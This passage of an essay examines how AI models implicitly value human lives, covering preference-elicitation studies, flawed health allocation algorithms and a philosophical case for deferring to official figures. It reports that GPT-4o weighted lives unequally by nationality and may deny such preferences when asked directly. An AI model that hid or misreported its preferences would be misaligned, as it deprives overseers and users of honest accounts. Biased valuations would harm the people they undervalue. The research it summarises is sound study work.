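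Treating a merely apparent conflict as real is the less serious mistake, because the user just has to answer an unnecessary question. If the system instead mistakes a political choice for a technical difference and resolves it silently, it has made a decision that belonged to a minister or to the user, and probably neither will notice.

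## What AI models do when no figure is given

A system can also set a price on a life without saying so when nobody gives it one. If a planner asks a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to choose between two road plans and supplies no VSL, its choice still implies one. Researchers have tried to infer such valuations from models' answers to thousands of short questions. The answers follow patterns, some of which would be alarming in a public agency, but the inferred valuations change a lot with the wording and the setting.

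### From forced choices to exchange rates

The best-known attempt is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. To compare lives, they used the same method on numbers of people from different countries:

1. Show the model two outcomes and ask which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. It may answer only "A" or "B". Ask again with the order swapped, so that a habit of picking the first option cancels out.
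2. Give each outcome a utility, a number with an average μ and a spread σ. Choose the numbers that best reproduce how often the model picked each outcome.
3. Do this for several quantities of the same thing, such as different numbers of people saved in one country, and fit a curve through the results.
4. Find the quantities at which two curves reach the same height. These give the exchange rate.

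The formulas for steps 2 and 3 are:

chance of picking x over y = Φ[(μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)]

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Φ converts the gap between two utilities into a probability, using the normal distribution. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the number of lives adds the same amount of utility.

Suppose the curves for countries X and Y both have *a* = 0.5, X's *b* is 0.8 higher, and the square root in the first formula equals 1. The model then picks one life in X over one life in Y about 79% of the time. One life in X matches N lives in Y when 0.5 × ln(N) = 0.8, so N is about 5. If *a* were 0.25, the model would still pick X about 79% of the time at equal numbers, but the exchange rate would be about 25 to 1. A high rate can therefore mean that the model's answers depend heavily on nationality, or that they hardly depend on how many people survive. People's answers can be just as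 insensitive to quantity when surveys ask them to value risk reductions.

The results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, drew the most attention. The model ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Its fitted exchange rate was roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

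The largest models answered consistently, with fewer than 1% of sampled triples forming a cycle, in which the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The log curves also fitted well, though the researchers left out cases where the fit was poor. But consistent answers to one kind of question can still give a misleading number.

### Wording and the missing third option

The question in step 1 doesn't specify that choosing one group means the other group dies, so a model could interpret it as asking which news would be better to hear. That might affect the answer, because news that somebody has recovered from a disease also implies that they had it, which is more surprising in some countries than in others.

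A critic reran the experiment with the published code, then made explicit that saving the people in one option meant the people in the other would die. GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. Nigeria still ranked above Japan, and Japan above the United States. For religion, the rate fell from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4.

The lead researcher replied that the question was meant to compare states of the world, and that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so hearing of a case reveals little about a country. He said that adding that the patients "would otherwise die" had barely changed the rates. But he conceded that the models have no single set of utilities, and that letting them reason before answering brought the rates much closer to one. The effect of reasoning strengthens the critics' case considerably, because anyone using a model to appraise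 a safety scheme would probably let it reason first, so the ten-to-one figure is a poor guide to the results they would get.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects to forcing models to choose. When the researchers let GPT-4o answer that it was indifferent, it consistently valued lives equally, regardless of nationality. Defenders of forced choice point out that economists also use it on people, and that an indifferent model will either pick at random or always pick "A", both of which average out to 50% when researchers swap the order of the options.

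This defence works for a model with no lean at all, but less well for one with a slight lean, which a flat curve can turn into a large exchange rate. However, a neutral option may let the model give the socially acceptable answer, as people often do in surveys. A tool that has to rank two rescue plans can't answer "neutral", so any lean that appears under forced choice could still affect its ranking.

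### Repeats on newer models

*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, applied a similar method to newer models in 2025 to compare how they weighted lives by race and sex. Only Grok 4 Fast was roughly egalitarian. This suggests that uneven rates weren't peculiar to GPT-4o, but the objections to the original method apply here too.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and includes a ranking of countries. The ranking is based on models' answers about which country's growing influence they would welcome more and which country they trust more to be a force for good. Neither question measures how much a model values the lives of people in those countries, so the ranking does not repeat the lives experiment, though the two are easy to confuse.

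Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) come closer to a replication in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes. Some outcomes prevented a death in one of seven world regions, and others involved gaining or owing up to $100 million. They asked the same questions with no context and while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

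The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. The exchange rates were much less stable. They were calculated as the ratio of two utilities, a simpler measure than the number of lives used in Mazeika and colleagues' method. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For money against human lives, it was 1.89 times the lowest. In a separate experiment on opinions about countries, changing the setting had a much larger effect than paraphrasing the question. Robustness checks usually rely on paraphrases, so they may miss this effect.

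Suppose a tool's implicit price were $4 million per death prevented in one setting. Multiplying that by 1.89 gives about $7.6 million. In the example of two road plans with a switching value of $5 million, that change would reverse the recommendation, even though the roads and the risks were the same.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of the five models, with a median shift of 3.68 times. In the school essay version, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for none of the regions in the news article, the Reddit post or the version without context. Trhlik and colleagues also found that the version without context, which earlier studies had treated as neutral, was often an outlier.

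### GPT-5.4 and 2,907 Americans

A model might still be a cheap way to find out what people think their own lives are worth. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories.

Each story described a whole life in a few paragraphs, including the person's work, family, hobbies and death. The researchers started from 28 templates and varied some details at random. Age at death ranged from 60 to 90, and household income from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical amount for the person's job. Some stories mentioned hardship at work or good health before the final illness. People chose which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. After exclusions, the researchers had 29,748 choices from 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 faced the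 same choices, once answering immediately and once after reasoning. It answered before the human results were published, so it couldn't have copied them.

The first two rows of the table convert the study's correlations into percentages. The last two compare how much income people and the model would trade for each attribute, with the human value set at 1.

| | People | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
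| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with a randomly chosen person | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Makes the same choice when asked again | 74% | 92% | 94% |
| Value of a longer life | 1 | 1.45 | 2.27 |
| Value of avoiding hardship at work | 1 | 0.69 | 1.75 |

GPT-5.4 predicted a stranger's choice better than another person did. The researchers estimate that people answered as if at random about 30% of the time, and in an average pair, a fifth of people truly preferred the less popular life. A consistent guesser who usually sides with the majority will predict better than a person who has unusual tastes and sometimes answers at random. GPT-5.4 sided with the majority in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% after reasoning, although both estimates are imprecise.

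The values for longevity come from dividing the response to a longer life by the response to a higher income. The model's immediate answers implied a value 1.45 times the human figure, a difference that could be due to chance. Its answers after reasoning implied a value 2.27 times the human figure, which is unlikely to be chance. Errors of these sizes would turn HHS's $611,000 per life year into about $885,000 or $1.4 million. Reasoning improved the model's predictions of which life people would choose but worsened its estimate of the trade-off between income and longevity, so designers can't assume that more reasoning brings a model's prices closer to people's.

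Giving the model each respondent's age, sex and family circumstances did not meaningfully improve its predictions, nor did adding their answers to questions about risk and money. The model seems to have learned what a typical American prefers, which may be enough to estimate a national average but not to advise a particular patient. The order of the stories also affected the model's immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

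This was a careful study, and it supports using models to design surveys or fill gaps in them. It doesn't supply a VSL, because its stories are about whole lives of known length, while a VSL comes from small changes in risk. Abdel Haq and colleagues also say the method's credibility depends on checks against human answers, and that they can't yet tell whether the model has learned people's preferences or their biases. A government with no human data couldn't tell whether its model was off by a factor of 1.45, 2.27 or much more.

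### The price of an hour and of a hotel room

The studies of time and comfort involve smaller stakes, but they are closer to real advice because the model chooses on behalf of a user. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, October 2026) asked five models whether a user should accept money for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. The questions differed only in the user's country and the amount offered, which rose from $1 to $25. The amount at which a model's answer switched from no to yes was its price for the hour.

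All five models set the highest average price for users in Europe, and four of them set the lowest for users in Africa. Across the models, the averages were $12.20 for Europe and $7.50 for Africa. The relative gap was much wider for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which averaged $6.30 for Europe and $1.10 for Africa. Since $1 was the lowest offer, GLM-5.2's real price for an African user's hour may be lower.

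The models may be using country as a proxy for income. Differences in average income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but at most about 40% for the other three. Economists often value time by what a person could have earned, so adjusting for income is defensible for some purposes. But no user requested this adjustment, and governments disagree about whether to make one when they value safety.

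The lives experiment found the opposite pattern, with GPT-4o ranking Nigeria and Pakistan above the United States. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is tentative, but it suggests that a single correction for or against richer countries wouldn't fix these valuations.

The wording of the question also affected the prices. Under two versions, Mistral Large 3 gave average prices of about $9 to $18, depending on the continent. Under a third, it gave $25 for every one of the 193 countries. Every offer was in US dollars, so the study by He and colleagues doesn't show what would happen if users saw their own currency. The study also cites a more encouraging result from Yan and colleagues, who found in 2026 that models' valuations of travel time were close to people's.

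Hotel rooms show how quickly a plausible price can become an absurd one. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between 240 pairs of rooms for a user, at HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The rooms differed in features such as the view, the floor and access to the hotel's club. Dividing the weight a model gave to a feature by the weight it gave to price yields the amount it would pay for that feature. An earlier study of hotel guests gave a human benchmark. These were the amounts for access to the club, in Hong Kong dollars:

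| | No details about the user | User on a business trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel guests | 437 | 513 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 849 | 92,562 |
| GPT-4o | 1,349 | 12,730 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | 9,746 |

HK$92,562 is almost 29 times the price of the most expensive room. The user's company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible, so the model gave price very little weight, and dividing by that tiny weight produced a huge figure. Giving price less weight was reasonable in that case, but it would be dangerous for a hospital tool to do the same because an insurer or the NHS was paying, since other patients would bear the cost.

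Showing the models three earlier choices in which the user took the more expensive room also raised the value of club access by 6 to 10 times. With Llama, cutting the words about breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the club lowered its value from HK$1,874 to HK$864. A planner who described one safety scheme at greater length than another might unintentionally tilt a recommendation in the same way.

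Reusens and colleagues list currency changes, paraphrasing and the order of the options among the things that influence these amounts. The currency effect is a problem for anyone comparing official figures, which come in different currencies. Reusens and colleagues also dropped several smaller models whose implied prices made no sense, in some cases because the model kept choosing the first room whatever it offered.

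### From stated choices to advice

This evidence does not show that GPT-4o would advise a government to let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person. To test that, researchers would have to give the model a realistic task, such as allocating a rescue budget, and change only the nationality of the people at risk.

Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that fitted utilities predict models' answers to open questions. When asked questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Critics reply that the question was obviously hypothetical. This objection has less force for decision-support software, whose output is also just an answer to a question. But a real appraisal comes with costs, death estimates and official guidance, and if a request for a school essay can change a model's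 valuations, that material surely can too.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. It repeated the forced-choice method, including for lives saved in different countries, and reports a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behaviour. It also tested whether saving more people from the same country gets a higher utility, a basic check that every such study needs.

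The most direct evidence on advice concerns the wording of risks. A doctor can describe the same operation as having a 95% chance of survival or a 5% chance of death. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that when the wording stressed the loss, models gave the option a higher risk score, and human readers found the advice more directive. The effect varied between models and between probabilities. An official price on life wouldn't necessarily remove the effect, because a model could apply the right price and still describe the risk as more or less alarming. Using ordinary code to multiply the expected deaths by the price would at least prevent the wording from affecting that calculation.

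None of these studies asked a model to state an official VSL or checked whether it applied one correctly. The method that He and colleagues used for waiting time would work for this with few changes. A tester could offer a model two road plans, one of which prevents four more deaths, and raise the extra cost of the safer plan from $4 million to $80 million. The extra cost at which the recommendation changes, divided by four, is the model's implicit price per death prevented. The tester would then supply the US transport department's figure of $14.2 million and run the test again. The recommendation should now change at $56.8 million. If it changed at $24 million in both runs, the model would still be valuing each death prevented at $6 million, even if its written answer quoted the department's figure.

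## How allocation algorithms have failed

Hospitals and insurers were using scoring software to ration care long before chatbots could give advice. Most of these scores don't assign a monetary value to a life, but they still weigh one patient's health against another's through design choices such as what the software predicts and how many years ahead it looks. Four cases from Britain and the United States are documented well enough to trace how those choices affected patients.

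### Predicting bills in place of illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and easier appointments. Places are limited, so the health systems buy software that scores each patient. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product that affected millions of people. The software used past insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost, and the health system offered help to those with the highest scores.

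The researchers had both the software's scores and the medical records for patients at a large hospital, which outsiders rarely get, so they could compare Black and White patients with the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker. At the cut-off for automatic referral, they had about 26% more chronic illnesses and showed more signs of uncontrolled disease.

The software didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But cost is a poor measure of illness when some people get less care than others. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $14,000 next year. The other can't easily get to a clinic and will cost $9,000. If the cut-off is $12,000, the programme helps the first patient and turns away the second, who probably needs it more.

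To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure comes from a simulation, and no hospital had made the change. But the researchers worked with the software's manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Once someone had found the problem, fixing it was fairly simple because the data needed to predict illness were already available.

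Predicting future cost is at least relevant if a programme exists to save money by avoiding expensive hospital stays. But the health systems were using the score to find people with complex health needs, and it made sick patients who weren't being treated look healthy because little was spent on their care.

### Five years of survival and no more

Until 2018, Britain offered livers from deceased donors to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient according to need. A national scheme then replaced this with a score for most patients. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, defines the score as a difference between two predictions:

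transplant benefit = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

The service ranks compatible patients by this number and offers the liver to the highest first.

Using only the second prediction would send livers to the patients closest to death, including some whom a transplant would barely help. Using only the first would favour people who were already fairly well. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* how the scheme's developers built both models from national registry data. They then simulated which patients in a separate group would have received livers under each model alone and under the combined score.

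The dispute is mainly about the five-year limit. Here is an invented example with two patients, both of whom would die within five years if they stayed on the list:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 62 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected survival without a transplant | 2.4 years | 1.8 years |
| Expected survival with one, counting only five years | 4.6 years | 4.3 years |
| **Benefit that the score counts** | **2.2 years** | **2.5 years** |
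| Expected survival with one, counting every year | 30 years | 12 years |
| Benefit over a whole lifetime | 27.6 years | 10.2 years |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain almost three times as many years. Discounting later years at 3%, as HHS does, would still leave the younger patient well ahead, with a lifetime gain of about 17 years compared with 8. The five-year limit is a much harsher form of discounting, because it gives full weight to a year of life in year five and none to one in year six.

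In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a submission to a review of the scheme, patient groups argued that the limit underestimates the benefit to younger people and that the service now has enough data to give later years more weight. They also objected to how the calculation treats age itself, quoting a finding that older patients who fall short of the usual minimum for joining the list can have a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease.

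These are different complaints. Ignoring gains after year five is a value judgement, which the service could change without new medical evidence. The claim that a fairly well older patient gains more over five years than a very ill younger one is a prediction, and if it is wrong, extending the limit to 20 years would not correct it.

People with liver cancer can lose out for a related reason. Many join the list while their liver still works reasonably well, and the danger comes from the tumour. Bilirubin builds up in the blood as the liver fails, and the typical cancer patient that NHS Blood and Transplant used as a baseline had a level of 22, compared with 62 for the typical patient without cancer. The cancer model does use the size and number of tumours, but the score counts only harm within the five-year window. A patient who would probably survive several years on the list therefore has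 less to gain in that window, and a death from the tumour in year six doesn't count at all.

NHS Blood and Transplant reports that it updated the score's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussions in its committees, it set the factor for whether a patient was in hospital to zero in the non-cancer models, even though the factor was statistically significant. The baseline patients in the original models had joined the list in 2006 and 2009. When the service examined how much those years mattered, it found no consistent trend within or between the cancer and non-cancer groups. As of September 2025, it had kept the five-year limit.

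In the scheme's defence, fewer people died on the waiting list in the short term after it began, and death rates on the list became roughly equal across ages. Livers moved from younger patients to older ones, as critics say, but older patients had previously been more likely to die waiting. Predictions also become less reliable further into the future. I think these are good reasons to give later years less weight, but not to ignore them.

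### Keeping to the predicted discharge date

After leaving hospital, many older Americans need a few weeks of daily nursing or physiotherapy in a skilled nursing facility. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits, pay for this only while the patient meets Medicare's criteria. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages these stays for its plans and uses a tool called nH Predict, which compares each patient with a database of about six million earlier ones. The tool estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function they will regain and where similar patients went afterwards, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

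An estimate like this is useful for arranging a wheelchair or help at home. It becomes dangerous if staff treat the typical stay as the right one, because past stays presumably depended on what insurers would pay for and who was at home to help, as well as on medical need.

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. The family paid for nearly a year of further care, until Lokken died. In the *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023), Lokken's estate and another family accuse the company of using AI "in place of real medical professionals" to cut off care that it owed.

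Reporters had already obtained internal naviHealth documents. According to Potter, these set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the tool projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if managers applied the target to averages, an employee who agreed to a longer stay for one patient would have needed shorter stays for others to meet it.

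UnitedHealth says that nH Predict has never denied anybody care. Its account of the process is quite specific:

- About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly working on stays already under way, can approve care but can't deny it.
- A coordinator who can't tell whether a stay is still necessary refers it to one of about 122 doctors.
- Only those doctors can refuse, and they apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the tool.

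Even by this account, the tool has some influence. The company says that coordinators use it to help set review dates for a stay, and each review ends in either an approval or a referral to a doctor. If the tool projects a short stay, the review may come sooner, and so could a refusal. The tool could therefore lengthen or shorten patients' care even if no doctor saw the projection. The documents in the case may show whether it did.

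The best-known number in the case, a "90% error rate", covers only the denials that patients appealed. The complaint alleges that about 90% of those were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with 99,800 denials that nobody checked. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate among the rest could be far below 90%. Even at 20%, almost 20,000 people would have lost care they were entitled to without appealing.

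The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is better evidence that something changed than the appeals are, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because naviHealth's reviewers and procedures arrived at the same time.

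The lawsuit won't decide whether the predictions were any good. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims are contract claims about whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs' main theory of damages, set out in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), is that members overpaid for cover that was worth less than the company had promised.

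In March 2026, the court at least partly granted six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of requests for evidence, according to Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth must hand over records of how it developed and used the tool, how its internal AI review board oversaw it, and how it evaluated the staff who recommend care. It doesn't have to disclose the source code, data or medical guidelines behind the tool, so the case may show how staff used the projections but not how accurate they were.

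No court has yet ruled on the central allegation or allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of all affected members. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for requesting that permission and December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. Those dates may slip, because Elkins's later *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth add a new defence, gave the plaintiffs' experts until 14 October and told both sides to propose new deadlines for the rest. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026) again denies all liability. Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) in that case gives the two sides until April 2027 to argue over whether it can proceed as a class action.

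### Paying reviewers from the savings

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, rarely required doctors to get approval before providing care. In January 2026 it started a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot requires advance approval for 41 types of service that officials consider prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private technology companies review the requests, and Medicare encourages them to use AI. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports officials' argument that prior approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, as well as complaints from doctors and patients who called the trial "horrendous".

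Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, using electronic health records from 2024 to June 2026. Steroid injections fell 15% below the level predicted from trends elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell by nearly 20%. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

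Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that use of services outside the pilot didn't change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. Levin-Scherz also notes that the records include patients who aren't on Medicare. If the new rules didn't affect those patients' care, the drop among Medicare patients must have been larger than 15% to 20%.

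Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the key question is whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and that the data aren't yet enough to answer it. A 15% fall could mean that reviewers stopped only useless injections, or that doctors gave up on patients because the paperwork took too long. The gap narrowed, which fits the second explanation at least a little, since many of the early problems were administrative.

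Those problems came to light because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) says about 1,000 pages of them show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) covers a later batch of letters in which Medicare confronted four of its six contractors. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the contractor had agreed to decide within three. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters. Medicare also questioned the Washington contractor's pattern of denials. The New Jersey contractor took responsibility and said it had mostly fixed the backlog, while the Arizona contractor blamed technical problems and a late start.

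Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. But 16 Washington hospitals surveyed in April reported that procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

The contractors' pay is more worrying than the late letters, because the payment arrangement will remain once the software works. Medicare gives each company a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. As safeguards, a human clinician must review every denial, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and poor scores on quality measures reduce its pay.

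The right to appeal is a weak safeguard if few people use it. Suppose a contractor earns 10% of the savings, so refusing a $1,000 injection brings in $100 and approving it brings in nothing. Potter reports that patients in private Medicare plans appealed about 12% of denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. At those rates, the contractor would lose its $100 on about one denial in ten, so it would still expect to earn roughly $90 per denial. The real percentages may well differ, but the contractor would have the same incentive to refuse whether or not the injection would help the patient.

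The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, though Congress could stop it sooner. A House committee voted in June to cut off its funding, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that has kept the pilot going expires on 11 December 2026.

### What a correct price would have changed

Of these four systems, a correct and published price on a year of life would have directly changed only the liver score. Nobody buys the livers, so any VSLY from £1 to £1 million would produce the same ranking. The ranking would change because a VSLY gives year six some value, which in the invented example would be enough to move the 30-year-old ahead of the 62-year-old. It would also revive the argument over age that EPA had in 2003, and older patients could reasonably object that they would die on the list more often. Publishing the weights wouldn't settle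 that argument, but it would have let patients and doctors have it before the scheme began.

The care-management software predicted costs rather than health gains, so a price per QALY could not have been applied to its output. Requiring the designers to state one might still have helped, because they would have had to ask how many QALYs each patient stood to gain and would have noticed that they had no estimate.

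nH Predict has the same gap. Suppose an extra week in a nursing facility costs $3,500. At HHS's $726,000 per QALY, the week is worth paying for if it gives the patient the equivalent of about two days in full health. At $100,000 per QALY, the bottom of the range that US insurers often cite, it needs to give about 13 days. A careful insurer could argue about which figure to use, but the tool predicts how long patients stay and not how much healthier the extra week makes them. Medicare's rules make the point moot in any case. A patient who meets the criteria is entitled to the care, whatever it costs per QALY, so if UnitedHealth cut off people who met them, its mistake had nothing to do with the price.

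If the law had allowed Medicare to use QALY thresholds for coverage, a price on life could have helped it choose which services to put in the pilot. But a price wouldn't have gotten the 459 late letters out on time or removed the contractors' incentive to refuse. Paying reviewers the same for approvals and refusals would address that incentive.

Wrong refusals also last longer when nobody looks for them. Private Medicare plans refused about 3.2 million requests in 2023, and patients did not appeal about 2.8 million of those refusals. If only one in ten of the unappealed refusals was wrong, that would be about 280,000 wrong refusals, nearly as many as were overturned on appeal. An insurer could measure the error rate, which plaintiffs are now guessing at, by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals, including ones that no patient appealed. This would work as well for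 a language model's recommendations as for nH Predict's.

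## The case for using the local figure

Most AI systems that advise on safety or health care are working for somebody, such as a transport department, a hospital or an insurer. The simplest way for them to deal with conflicting prices on life is to use the price that this body has already adopted. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. The decision belongs to a body that has to answer for it.
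2. That body has fixed a figure for decisions of this kind.
3. An adviser should serve the body's decision, not replace it.
4. So the adviser should use the body's figure.

Suppose a tool ranks road schemes for the US Department of Transportation, and rebuilding one junction would cost $13 million for each death it prevents. The department values preventing a death at $14.2 million, so the junction is worth rebuilding. But the tool's designer has read Banzhaf's review and thinks the true figure is nearer $10 million in today's prices. If the designer enters $10 million without telling the department, it will unknowingly turn down schemes that are worth building under its own policy.

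The argument doesn't require $14.2 million to be correct. A designer who thinks the figure is too high can still use it, just as an accountant applies a tax rate she would vote to cut. This makes deference useful when experts disagree. But if the department asks whether its VSL is too high, a tool that simply plugs in $14.2 million can't help answer the question.

### Legitimacy, expertise and predictability

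People who defend local figures usually have three reasons in mind, and these fail in different circumstances.

The transport department has a more legitimate claim than a software company to decide how much drivers and taxpayers will spend on safer roads, because it answers to a president and a Congress that voters can remove. Its accountability is weak, since no legislature voted for the $14.2 million figure and Canadians who breathe American soot have no vote, but a software company isn't accountable to voters at all.

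Officials' expertise gives people a reason to believe an official figure as well as to use it. HHS's range comes from nine studies that met explicit quality criteria, and few hospital managers or road engineers could do that review themselves. Expertise is probably the weakest reason for an AI system to defer, because the system can read the whole VSL literature quickly and may understand the statistics better than the officials who last updated the guidance. It also gives no reason to defer when officials choose a figure for reasons other than evidence.

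Using the local figure makes public decisions more predictable, which helps anyone who has to plan around them. A drug company can work out before a trial what price the health service is likely to accept, and two offices of one agency will treat the same risk alike even if they bought their software from different vendors. A figure can provide this benefit without being good, as long as it is stable, just as it matters little which side of the road drivers use as long as they all use the same one. Predictability also can't show that the figure should be local, because one figure for the whole government would be at least as predictable.

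### When following an authority is justified

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed an influential account of when people should follow an authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out its main test, the normal justification thesis. Under this test, people should follow an authority's directives if doing so would lead them to act better, judged by the reasons that already apply to them, than trying to work from those reasons themselves. Raz adds that the directives should reflect those same reasons, and that they then replace the reasons instead of being weighed alongside them.

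Replacement explains why the road tool shouldn't average the designer's $10 million with the department's $14.2 million, which would give $12.1 million and make the junction fail. The department should already have weighed the studies behind the designer's view when it set its figure. Counting them again takes part of the decision away from the department.

An authority's directives replace only the reasons within its scope. In the encyclopedia's example, an employee can't refuse a manager's task because another one would be more efficient, but the manager's authority may not extend to dangerous or immoral tasks. An official VSL likewise settles only what preventing a death is worth. If the tool detects that the traffic model has left out a school beside the junction, it can still report the omission while deferring to the official figure.

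Some philosophers object that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case, and that checking every case for exceptions brings back all the thinking the rule was supposed to save. Raz's answer is to make exceptions only in clear cases. Software can do this fairly easily. The tool doesn't need to reconsider the choice between $10 million and $14.2 million for every junction, but it should detect a figure entered in 2006 dollars or a field left at zero.

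Under Raz's test, an authority binds only those who would do better by following it. But even if a model knows more about the VSL than the department, that knowledge gives the department a reason to listen without giving the model a right to overrule the department. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the similar example of a client who would make more money by following a financial adviser's instructions. The adviser still has no right to demand obedience, and the client doesn't have to account to the adviser for ignoring the instructions.

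Darwall meant the example as an objection to Raz, and it does expose a gap. So does the case of George, who opposes the Nazis but accepts a job running one of their weapons factories because he will be worse at it than anyone else. George serves his own cause best by following Nazi orders, so Raz's test seems to give the Nazis authority over him, which is hard to believe. One response is that authority also requires a minimally just system. A government that valued deaths in one ethnic group at half the figure it used for others would fail this condition, even if its figures were stable and well publicised.

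Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, acknowledges that the account may look too thin, and defends a modified version. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the account can't explain democratic authority, because the authority of a democratic decision doesn't come only from how good the outcome is. Raz allows that deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding well, as when someone chooses a present for a parent. If the same is true of a country deciding what to spend on safety, a model's superior expertise wouldn't entitle it to choose the figure. The case for capable AI systems deferring to the local figure therefore depends mostly on legitimacy.

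Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, but it makes a sensible rule for software. If a tool can't verify who issued a figure, or whether it is still in force, it can't yet establish whether there is anything to defer to.

### Hard cases for each premise

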